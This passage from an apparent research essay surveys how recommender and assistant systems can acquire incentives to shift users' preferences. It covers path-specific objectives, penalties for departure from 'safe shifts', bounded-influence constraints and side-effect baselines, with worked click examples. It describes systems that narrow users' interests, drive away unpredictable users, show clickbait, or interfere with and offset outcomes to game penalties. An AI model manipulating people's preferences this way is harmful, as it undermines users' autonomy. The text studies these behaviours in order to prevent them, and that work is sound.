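Defecting always gains 0.5 in the present round and loses 1 in the next. The learners were trained on the present round only, so they should defect, and ordinary ones nearly always did.

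Then they added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Each learner still had a horizon of one round, but the selection step favoured learners that had cooperated earlier and were now collecting the benefit. Designers who shorten the horizon to remove an incentive can therefore bring it back through another part of training.

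Q-learning also went wrong without selection, in 10 of 30 runs with a particular starting set-up. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, and this made cooperating look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. Each learner acts in a separate copy of the environment, and the learners switch copies at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner takes over its copy, so it gains no advantage in selection. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

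### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a *loyalty*, which determines how often its users show up, and a level of interest in each type of article. One step of the simulation goes as follows.

1. The simulation draws a user at random, with more weight on loyal types.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, picks the type of article to put at the top.
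3. The user clicks on an article, usually of a type that interests them.
4. The loyalty of that user type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in that type of article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales all its interests to keep their overall size constant, so its interest in other articles falls slightly.

Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules so that users come to like whatever the recommender shows them. Clicks are easiest to predict when most users are of one type and have narrow interests. But each network trains only to predict the current click, so its own training doesn't reward it for narrowing anyone's interests. That reward comes from population-based training, which compares the accuracy of 20 networks every ten steps and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

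Over 20 runs, accuracy rose faster with this selection than without it. Users' interests also changed faster and ended up further from where they started. The mix of users shifted faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Some of the extra change might come from better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same accuracy. The networks with selection caused more change than those without when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong networks could respond to the incentive. The pattern also required a roughly even mix of users at the start and loyalty that changed faster than interests.

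Context swapping didn't help here. The copies started with the same users, but the users' tastes diverged between copies, so each swap gave a network users whose tastes differed from the ones it had been learning.

Farquhar and colleagues reused this simulation in 2022 to test path-specific objectives. They treated users' interests as the delicate state and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. They kept the selection step but computed its score from imputed interests instead of users' actual interests. The imputed interests came from a policy baseline of random recommendations, a state rule or a fixed state.

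All three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts by the end of training, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate, which led to more drift by the end.

Path-specific training removed the incentive to shift users' interests, but it only slowed the drift, because the simulated interests weren't stable. Even a policy that recommended articles at random caused some drift, since users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender adds to this drift, even without an incentive to, because it shows people the same topics more often.

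Loyalty also kept changing much as before, which Farquhar and colleagues intended because they had treated it as robust. Krueger and colleagues were more worried about such changes. A recommender can also improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict. Their example is a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and alienates moderates. The path-specific recommender still has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict.

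These are early simulations with small networks, and the "users" are a few equations. They are decent evidence that selection can bring back an incentive and that a path-specific score can weaken it. They give little evidence about how fast real people's interests would drift, because the researchers chose the numbers that determine the simulated drift. They also measure change, not harm. Farquhar and colleagues could write a corrected reward for the game with the person on the path, but not for this simulation, because they didn't know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

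### An indifferent system doesn't protect anyone

One objection to path-specific objectives is that they give a system no incentive to prevent harm to the reader's taste. The system will show the second reader outrage for a gain of 0.1 clicks per item, however bad the effect on her. It also won't counteract harm caused by others. Carey gives the example of politically motivated content creators who lead users towards extremism. The designers might want a recommender to suppress such content, but a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to do so.

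Krueger and colleagues reply that having no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than having an incentive to preserve them, since an incentive to preserve them would also discourage changes that come from good arguments. Carey agrees when the worry is deliberate manipulation. But when designers can say clearly how the state should behave and want to prevent any drift from that, he recommends penalizing impact instead.

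A middle option is for the designers to penalize the system for showing certain items, regardless of how those items affect anyone's taste. If each outrage item carries a penalty of 0.15, showing outrage twice scores 1.1 for the second reader under the path-specific objective, the mixed plans score 1.15, and showing gardening twice scores highest, at 1.2. Her actual taste still doesn't enter the score, so the system has no incentive to control it. Someone has to know which items do harm. That seems easier than ranking people's tastes, although the penalty won't help with harm that nobody has noticed.

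The objection is therefore strongest where the state is unstable and nobody can say which content is responsible. In that situation, a path-specific objective removes only one cause of harm.

### Planning with a false model

The other objection is that the system plans badly because it ignores its actual influence on the delicate variable. Carey describes its task as "imagining that it cannot influence" this variable, so its plans may depend on clicks that users won't make.

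The system acts just as if it believed it had no influence on a user's taste, but it doesn't have to believe anything false. It can have an accurate model of how items change people's tastes, and it needs one to estimate what the user's taste would have been under a trusted policy. It acts this way because its score leaves out the change.

A better reply is that the system can check the user's taste again before each decision, as the ice-cream agent did. It can then be wrong only about what happens next, which limits the damage, but it also serves whatever taste its earlier choices have produced.

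The remaining errors can still do harm. Suppose a clickbait item gets 0.8 clicks but makes the reader trust the platform less, so that the reliable item she sees next gets 0.3 clicks instead of 0.6. An ordinary system that maximizes total clicks over two steps scores clickbait first at 1.1 and two reliable items at 1.2, so it avoids the clickbait. If the designers have declared her trust delicate, the path-specific system calculates her later clicks as if her trust were unchanged, scores clickbait first at 1.4, and shows it to her. Both she and the platform end up worse off than under the ordinary objective.

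The designers can avoid this by treating trust as robust, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. The later losses then count again, so the system stops showing her clickbait. But it also regains an incentive to control her trust, whether by being reliable or by flattering her.

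## Penalising departure from a natural preference trajectory

A path-specific score does not account for how the reader's taste actually changes. The alternative is to predict that change and penalise the system for it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose training a model to predict how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that has not yet been deployed, and penalising changes that differ from ones the designers trust. Designers can also use the model without the penalty to compare several recommenders before they release one.

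### Estimating preferences that nobody can observe

A platform can record what it showed a user and what she chose, but not what she prefers. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat preferences as part of a hidden internal state. At each step $t$, the system shows the user a *slate* (a list of items), she picks an item $x_t$, and her internal state changes depending on the slate. Her preferences $u_t$ and the items are vectors in the same space. Her engagement with the chosen item is $u_t^\top x_t$, which is high when the item matches her preferences.

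Inferring preferences from choices requires a *choice model*, a rule that gives the probability of each choice for given preferences and a given slate. Suppose our first reader sees one gardening item and one outrage item, and picks between them in proportion to her click rates. With her original taste, her click rates are 0.4 for outrage and 0.6 for gardening, so she picks outrage 40% of the time. With her altered taste, they are 0.9 and 0.6, so she picks outrage 60% of the time. If both tastes were equally likely beforehand, one outrage pick raises the probability of the altered taste to 60%, and two in a row raise it to 69%. The same picks would give different probabilities under a different choice model.

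Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know this rule, because they think preferences are otherwise too hard to infer. They don't assume that anyone knows how preferences change, which Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, had written into their simulation by hand. A neural network learns this from records of past slates and choices:

1. The network reads a user's slates and choices so far, and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences.
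2. The choice model turns this distribution and the next slate into a probability for each possible choice.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the choice she actually made more probable.

To predict the effects of a new recommender, the designers start from a user's real history. The new recommender picks a slate, the model draws a choice at random from its predicted probabilities, and both are added to the history as if they had happened. Repeating this gives one possible future, and averaging over many futures gives a forecast of the user's preferences. The forecast involves histories that no past recommender produced, so it relies on the network generalising beyond its data. A later section discusses whether we can trust it to do so for real users, which is a question of identification.

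The penalty also needs an estimate of how this user's preferences would have developed if the platform had used some other recommender from the start. The estimate has to begin with her initial preferences, because the present recommender may already have changed them. One network infers those initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates how they would have developed under the other recommender.

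### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define which changes are bad. They list some changes they somewhat trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They use two:

- Her preferences stay as they were at the start. They call this very crude, since people's preferences change anyway.
- Her preferences follow the path they would take under a recommender that picks content at random. They call this the *natural preference shift*. Ideally they would use the path of someone who could see all the content and freely decide how her tastes develop, but nobody can collect data from such a person. (The next section asks whether random content is a fair substitute.)

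They then need a measure of how far a recommender's effect is from a safe shift. For a policy $\pi$, they use

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t^\pi$ is the item the user chooses under $\pi$ and $u_t^\pi$ is the preferences she then has. The first term is her actual engagement with the items she chose. The second is the engagement that the same items would have brought if her preferences had followed the safe shift.

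For the first reader, we can use clicks as engagement and her original taste as the safe shift.

| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks with original taste | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Gardening, outrage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Outrage, gardening | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Outrage, outrage | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Outrage followed by gardening has a distance of 0 even though it changes her taste, because $D$ reflects a change only through the items she actually chooses, and the changed taste doesn't affect her gardening clicks.

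### The penalty as a weighted average

Let $R$ be total engagement under the user's actual preferences and $S$ the total for the same items under the safe-shift preferences, so that $D = R - S$. Subtracting the distance with weight $\nu$ gives

$$R - \nu D = R - \nu(R - S) = (1 - \nu)R + \nu S.$$

For $\nu$ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two evaluations. For the first reader, outrage twice scores $1.3 - 0.5\nu$ and gardening twice always scores 1.2, so the penalty reverses the choice once $\nu$ exceeds 0.2.

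When $\nu = 1$, only $S$ remains. For this reader, $S$ equals the path-specific score with her original taste as the fixed state, so smaller values of $\nu$ give an objective between the ordinary one and the path-specific one.

The two methods give different scores when the user picks from a slate. A path-specific score would use her default taste both to predict her pick and to value it, whereas $S$ uses the default taste only to value the pick she makes with her actual taste. Take the slate with one item of each kind, and use her original taste to value a gardening pick at 0.6 and an outrage pick at 0.4. If her taste hasn't changed, she picks gardening 60% of the time and the slate is worth 0.52 on average. If it has changed, she picks gardening 40% of the time and the slate is worth 0.48. The system therefore gains 0.04 per slate by keeping her taste unchanged, which is a control incentive.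 Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this drawback for a system trained only to stay close to initial preferences.

In this formula, $\nu$ shouldn't go above 1, because actual engagement would then have a negative weight and the system could gain by making people enjoy their choices less.

This limit matters for the second reader, who liked outrage from the beginning. Showing her outrage twice earns 1.6 clicks, or 1.4 if her taste had stayed the same, so its distance is only 0.2. The best other plans score 1.3 with a distance of 0, so the penalty would change what the system shows her only if $\nu$ exceeded 1.5. No weighted average therefore protects her taste, and neither does a path-specific objective. A flat deduction for changing her taste, whatever the effect on clicks, would work better for her, because any deduction above 0.3 would make the system start with gardening.

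Carroll and colleagues apply the penalty for both safe shifts at once. The objective is then a weighted average of three terms: engagement under actual, initial and natural preferences. They give the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to a $\nu$ of one third for each penalty, and describe the mixture as a way of hedging their bets about how to value a change in preferences. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds the distance to the reward, which would encourage shifts, but the derivation below it subtracts the distance.)

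### A simulation with known preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users because checking estimates of preferences requires knowing the true ones. Items and preferences are directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 when an item points the same way as the user's preferences and −1 when it points the opposite way. Users start with preferences around 130°.

Users choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80°, and much more predictably near 270°. Predictable users more reliably pick the items that suit them, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users' preferences into one of these regions. Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would have an incentive to shift preferences.

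The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic model in which people partly choose what to like. Users expect future slates to resemble the most common content in the latest one, and they tend to move towards preferences that would make this content more enjoyable. They also weigh their present preferences heavily, so their preferences change gradually.

In the first test, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored recommenders using the true rule of preference change instead of the learned networks. They call this *oracle* access. Each recommender could choose among six kinds of slate. "One-step" recommenders have a horizon of one period.

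| Recommender | Engagement, actual preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement and concentrated users' preferences in one region. Users would have got almost nothing from the items they ended up choosing if they had kept their initial preferences. They would have got slightly less with their natural preferences, because random content drew most users towards the other region. The one-step recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction but less strongly, although it had no incentive to change them.

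With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept preferences much closer to both safe shifts. Its engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below that of the one-step recommender with no penalty. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly indicates that training worked, because the sum gives equal weight to the same three terms that the penalised recommender was trained to maximise. Carroll and colleagues argue that the sum is a better stand-in for what users value than engagement alone, but the experiment doesn't test that claim. They also compared plots of users' preferences over time and judged the penalised recommender's effects to be closer to the safe shifts.

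The last row also shows that the "distance" from initial preferences can be negative. Engagement under initial preferences (6.21) is higher than actual engagement (5.28), so the distance is −0.93. Users' preferences had changed so that they liked their chosen items less, and under the formula this counts in the system's favour. Positive and negative differences can also cancel. If a recommender makes someone enjoy half of her items more and the other half less, $D$ may be zero even though her preferences have changed a lot.

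### Results with a learned model of users

Real designers wouldn't have oracle access, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained only on slates and choices. They used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. In half the histories, the recommender showed an even mix of content 80% of the time. This is close to the random recommender that defines natural preferences, so the networks had plenty of relevant data for that comparison.

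On held-out histories, the network predicted people's next preferences almost as well as exact inference with the true rule of change. It still did well with a moderately wrong choice model, but larger errors made its estimates worse. Such errors also worsened its predictions of what people chose, and designers could detect those worse predictions with real users. The network's estimates of how a particular user's preferences would have developed under random content were somewhat less accurate.

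Carroll and colleagues then used the networks to train long-horizon recommenders on simulated users and to estimate the summed metric.

| Users in training | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| True dynamics | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned dynamics | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned dynamics | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised recommender trained on learned dynamics did nearly as well with the true users as the one trained on them directly. The estimates also rank both penalised recommenders far above both unpenalised ones. They reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders, although Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the ordering of the policies. This reversal is minor because the two recommenders' scores are close.

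The estimates are also much too favourable to the unpenalised recommenders, which is more worrying. For the one trained on learned dynamics, the estimated sum is more than twice the true one, and the estimated distance from natural preferences is about 5.0 when the true distance is about 8.2. A designer would still see a large shift, but the model underestimates how much this recommender changes users, probably because the recommender leads them into histories unlike those in the data.

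Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is idealised. They expect real preferences to depend on users' beliefs about the world as well as on the content users expect to see, and think that capturing this might take far more data from more varied recommenders. They also say that not every real platform will give a system the incentive they built into theirs. Designers could avoid the choice model by predicting and comparing behaviour alone, but would then have no estimate of preferences. "Preferences" here means whatever drives a person's choice at the moment, which may differ from what she wants in the long run.

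They also concede that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete. If a recommender introduces the reader to astronomy and she comes to love it, her preferences depart from both safe shifts, and the penalty applies just as it would if she had developed a taste for outrage.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* replaces the penalty with a hard limit called *bounded influence*, which is one of the proposal's five constraints. The limit rules out certain policies however well they score, whereas enough engagement can outweigh a penalty.

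Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy under consideration, $\pi_0$ a baseline policy and $d$ a measure of distance. The gap between the two policies at step $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

The designers may use $\pi$ only if it satisfies both

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t.$$

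$B$ limits cumulative influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits influence at every step. The baseline may be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. If the designers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare how the person would act in a fixed situation under each policy.

In the readers' case, suppose the baseline is showing gardening twice, and the gap is 1 if a reader's taste in the second period differs from what it would be under the baseline. If either $B$ or $\delta_{\max}$ is below 1, the system cannot show outrage first. The gap includes changes in taste that don't affect clicks, so this limit protects the second reader's taste in the second period, which no weighted average did. The system would then show her gardening followed by outrage. That may change her taste, but only after the last period that the budget covers.

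The budget limits the sum of the gaps over time, so a lasting change uses more of it than a temporary one of the same size. A gap of 0.5 uses 0.5 of the budget if it lasts one step and 5 if it lasts ten.

The per-step limit is meant to limit the speed of change, but it doesn't quite do so because it restricts how far the person is from the baseline at each step. Suppose $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.5. A system that moves someone's preferences by 0.5 in a single step and then holds them there satisfies the limit, but a system that moves them by 0.1 per step breaks it at the sixth step. To limit speed, the designers would have to restrict how much the gap can change from one step to the next.

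Another weakness is that $\Delta(t)$ compares averages. Suppose a person would stay at 0 on a political scale under the baseline, and a policy moves her to −1 or +1 with equal probability. Her expected position is still 0, so the gap is 0 and the constraint allows the policy. Carey's definition of an impact incentive avoids this problem because it measures the distance first and then averages, which gives 1 in this case.

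*Constructive Alignment* presents only a formal sketch and doesn't test the constraint experimentally. It deliberately leaves the distance, the baseline and both limits for others to specify.

### Penalties on opinions in a social network

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, offers a closely related proposal. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models users whose opinions respond to their friends, their own inner beliefs and the recommendations they see. The baseline is the set of opinions users would settle on without recommendations.

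For one user and one topic, let $x$ be her opinion, $x_{\text{eq}}$ her baseline opinion and $u$ the position that the recommended content takes. The recommender tries to minimise the total over time of

$$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_D\,(x - x_{\text{eq}})^2 + w_U\,u^2.$$

The first term rewards content that agrees with the user, as a stand-in for engagement. The other terms penalise extreme opinions, departure from the baseline and strong recommendations. Unlike $D$, the penalty for departure can't be negative, and it counts every change in opinion, including changes that don't affect engagement.

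Mariano and Frasca derive a condition on the weights. In this simple case, it is

$$w_D + w_P > \frac{w_E^2}{4w_U}.$$

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the recommender picks the $u$ that minimises the cost at that moment, which is $w_E x / 2w_U$. The terms in $x^2$ then add up to $(w_D + w_P - w_E^2/4w_U)\,x^2$. If the bracket is negative, a sufficiently extreme opinion always lowers the cost, because the reward for agreement grows faster than the penalties. With $w_E = 2$ and $w_U = 1$, for example, $w_D$ and $w_P$ must add up to more than 1. When the condition holds, opinions settle under the best policy. Mariano and Frasca give three small examples where it fails. In two, opinions grow without limit, and in the third there is no best policy. So a penalty for departure isn't enough if its weight is too small.

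The two penalties on opinions can also conflict. If a user's baseline opinion is 0.8, the penalty for departure is lowest at 0.8 and the penalty for extreme opinions is lowest at 0. With equal weights, their sum is lowest at 0.4, so the system can reduce its total penalty by moderating a view that she would have held without it. The penalty on extreme opinions also requires designers to decide which opinions are better, which Farquhar and colleagues hoped to avoid for delicate states. The baseline differs from a natural trajectory too, because it is where she would end up, not where she would be at each moment. If she hasn't reached that point yet, the system can reduce its penalty by hurrying her there.

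Mariano and Frasca assume that the recommender observes everyone's opinions and knows exactly how they change, but acknowledge that a real platform would have to estimate both from sparse and noisy data. Their follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), keeps the penalty for departure but lets each recommendation depend on only some people's opinions. A numerical example on a social network shows the trade-off between using less information and performing well.

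Some methods model changing preferences without penalising the change. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) predict how recommendations affect users' interests, but they balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content. They must therefore judge which content is harmful, but they don't need a baseline for the user.

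Users can also limit the drift themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who decides how far she will let her opinion move and clicks less often to stay within that limit. Someone who always clicks ends up with a mixture of her initial opinion and the recommended position. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, extend the idea to a social network and find that a person who adapts her clicking limits her expected drift better than one with a fixed policy, if everyone else stays passive. This works without the platform's cooperation, but she has to notice that her opinion is drifting, and she misses some content she would have liked.

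## Choosing what the user is compared with

Both families of methods need a baseline, but most of the proposals don't specify which one to use. Carroll and colleagues (2024) write that anyone who says a system influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?" The choice of baseline can change what the system should show the user.

For the first reader, let $q$ be her click rate on outrage in the second period under the chosen baseline. A path-specific score uses $q$ in place of her actual response. If the baseline holds her taste fixed, $q$ is 0.4. If it instead includes her friends' influence, and they would have drawn her into outrage anyway, $q$ is 0.85.

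| Plan | Score with $q$ = 0.4 | Score with $q$ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gardening, outrage | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| Outrage, gardening | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outrage, outrage | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Gardening twice beats outrage twice by 0.4 when her taste is frozen. With the other baseline, outrage twice beats gardening twice by 0.05, and the best plan is gardening followed by outrage. The best second item changes when $q$ passes 0.6. Penalties are just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. If outrage twice earns 1.3 actual clicks in both cases, its distance $D$ from the baseline is 0.5 with the frozen taste and 0.05 with the other baseline.

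### The user as she was at the start

Comparing the user with her initial state assumes that she wouldn't have changed on her own, so any change counts as influence, whoever caused it. This assumption is reasonable over ten minutes but much less so over a year. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user, Charlie, wanted at the outset. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

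Researchers studying side effects have met the same problem with agents in small simulated worlds. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) covers agents that lose reward for disturbing their surroundings. One way to measure disturbance is to compare the current state with the initial state, called the *starting-state baseline*. The paper tests this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. An agent with no penalty leaves the dish alone. An agent with a starting-state penalty takes the dish off the belt, because nothing can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*.

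A later paper makes the idea exact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, set the reward for the task to zero, so that the agent receives only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the expected total of that extra reward from the starting state $s_0$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the default policy. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

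$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

In other words, the agent can gain by departing from the default even when it has no job to do.

Comparing a user with her starting taste can lead a system to interfere with the influence of other people in her life. If her friends take her to concerts and she starts to love jazz, a system penalized for any distance from her starting taste can reduce the penalty by hiding jazz from her. A path-specific system with the same baseline would keep recommending as if she had never been to the concerts.

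### What would have happened without the system

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere with it. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison in their 2024 definition of influence. A policy influences a user if the probabilities of the paths her state could take differ from those under the inaction policy. This definition counts both good and bad changes as influence, and it assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning.

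The inaction baseline causes a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. This time, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. But in the inaction world the vase breaks, so after the rescue the agent keeps receiving a penalty for the difference between its intact vase and the broken one. It does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

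A language app could do the same to a learner. Suppose it earns 5 points when she passes a French exam. Without the app, she would have lost interest in French, so the app loses 0.1 points for every week she still enjoys it. Over the next two years, the penalty would exceed 10 points, so the app scores highest if it helps her pass the exam and then bores her until she loses interest.

Offsetting also depends on how the designers measure distance. Krakovna and colleagues favour *relative reachability*, which penalises the agent only for making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. The rescue then incurs little penalty, since an agent can still break an intact vase but can't mend a broken one. I expect this to help less with preferences, because the learner can stop studying French, but it isn't clear that she can go back to never having enjoyed it.

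### Starting the comparison again at each step

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, with everything before that unchanged. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, so the app would gain nothing by undoing its work later.

But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had then done nothing. The 2018 paper deals with this through *inaction rollouts*, which simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state and compare the two futures. Together with relative reachability, this avoided both interference and offsetting in the tests.

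Two years later, four of the same five researchers recommended running the baseline from the start instead. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with an agent that has to open a door to leave for a shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In a baseline that runs from the start, the agent never opens the door and the vase stays intact, so closing the door after leaving avoids a penalty. They also prove that their new measure creates no interference incentive with this baseline, though only in deterministic environments.

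Something similar could happen if the reader asks an assistant for an election result and it turns on news alerts so that she gets it. If they stay on, the alerts gradually make her more anxious about politics. The stepwise baseline penalizes the assistant when it turns them on but gives it no reason to turn them off after the election.

The methods in the previous sections also differ in which state of the user they start from. The policy baseline that Farquhar and colleagues define starts from her state at each new decision, as a stepwise baseline does. The natural preferences in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues start from her initial state. After a year of use, the policy baseline takes all of the system's past influence on her as given, while that influence still shows up as a departure from the natural trajectory. The policy baseline is therefore poor at detecting slow, cumulative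 change. The natural trajectory can detect such change, but a penalty based on that trajectory may push the user back towards tastes she lost long ago.

### Random feeds, old feeds and rules

A random recommender is easier to simulate than a world without the platform. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use it partly as an approximation to having no recommender at all. It does remove the recommender's choices, but it keeps the catalogue. With an even mix of items, $q$ is 0.65 for the first reader, as in the earlier example. If nine in ten items are outrage, then

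$$q = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85,$$

and outrage twice beats gardening twice. So people who flood a platform with outrage also make a taste for outrage look natural. And random feeds changed users' preferences in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues.

Another option is to compare with an older or trusted policy and count only departures from what it would have done as influence. Researchers have debated which baseline to use when measuring *algorithmic amplification*, which is how much a platform's ranking spreads some content beyond the reach it would otherwise have. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say the most common baseline is perhaps a feed with the newest posts first. Other studies compare with a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. A newest-first feed isn't neutral, since it gives the most space to whoever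 posts most often.

An old policy is most misleading as a baseline when it had the same fault as the new one. If the previous recommender also showed the first reader outrage twice, $q$ is 0.9 and the distance for showing outrage twice is zero. The new recommender then appears to have no influence on her, although both recommenders changed her taste.

Designers who can't simulate any alternative system can use a rule for how people usually change. This assumes that the usual pattern fits the individual. Suppose the rule is that favourite interests strengthen over time, and it predicts that the second reader's click rate for outrage will rise from 0.7 to 0.9. All of the system's influence on her then counts as natural, even if she would have tired of outrage on her own. If designers learn the rule from people who were already using recommenders, it also includes some of the influence it is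 supposed to leave out.

### A user who has seen everything

Random content is only a stand-in for the ideal that Carroll and colleagues describe, an "omniscient" user with access to everything. Against that ideal, even ordinary limits on reading time count as a distortion.

The idea is similar to *ideal observer theory* in philosophy, which judges actions from the standpoint of an idealised observer. It also resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in AI safety, *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that real people may never be able to reach such an idealised state, and that using it as a standard would require further value judgements.

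Scoring items by the taste of someone who has already read everything can also give bad recommendations. Someone who has read every gardening article has no use for a beginner's guide, so the system would hide the guide from an actual beginner. There may also be more than one set of tastes she could have. If early reading affects what she makes of later reading, the same articles in a different order could leave her with different tastes.

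### "No system" when the system is an assistant

Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent has an action with the same effect as switching it off for one step. They also mention another definition, from Armstrong and Levinstein, in which nobody ever switches the agent on. The two may be nearly equivalent for a robot in a small grid, but they can differ greatly for an assistant that answers questions.

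Suppose someone asks an assistant whether her city should ban cars from the centre. After reading the reply, she rates her support for a ban at 60 out of 100. How much the reply influenced her depends on what would have happened instead.

| What happens instead | Her support | Influence of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant returns a blank reply | 50 | +10 |
| The assistant declines to answer | 45 | +15 |
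| She asks a rival assistant | 65 | −5 |
| She asks a friend | 40 | +20 |

The first two rows differ because silence can affect her too. She may take a blank reply for a technical fault, but a refusal may make her think something is wrong with the question, or with the ban. If she has relied on the assistant every day for a year, a day of silence may upset her. Switching it off for one step therefore doesn't show what she would be like if she had never used it.

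Supposing that the assistant had never existed avoids this problem but introduces another, *substitution*, because she would probably have used something else. Suppose two rival assistants both slant their answers, and either one would move her from 50 to 65. If we remove one, she asks the other and still ends up at 65. By this comparison neither influences her, although together they account for 15 points. Removing both gives the right total, but in a world where nobody uses such products, her friends' opinions would also be different.

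I don't think "no system" has one correct meaning. A company deciding whether to launch an assistant needs to know what people would otherwise use. To judge whether the wording of a reply swayed someone, it is better to compare it with another reply, such as an even-handed summary of the arguments. The baseline is then a trusted policy rather than inaction, and somebody has to choose and defend that policy.

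Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice but still find it useful for theoretical analysis. They say designers should be especially careful about influence in settings where inaction is hardest to define. *Constructive Alignment* goes further and argues that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral".

### Does the baseline have to be neutral?

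One reply is that the baseline only has to be acceptable. Carroll and colleagues defend safe shifts similarly, claiming only that "things shouldn't go too bad" if a recommender stays close to those shifts.

I think this works as a defence of a safety margin. A random feed shapes people's tastes, but that matters less if nobody objects to the result. Designers also only have to vouch for one process, such as teaching by a good human tutor, which is easier than ranking everyone's political beliefs.

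Distance from an acceptable baseline measures how far a person is from one tolerable outcome, which may be very different from how much the system changed her. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to represent what happens by default, even when the default is bad, so that the comparison excludes whatever the agent didn't cause. They leave open how to choose that baseline. An acceptable baseline that differs from the default can't exclude those effects.

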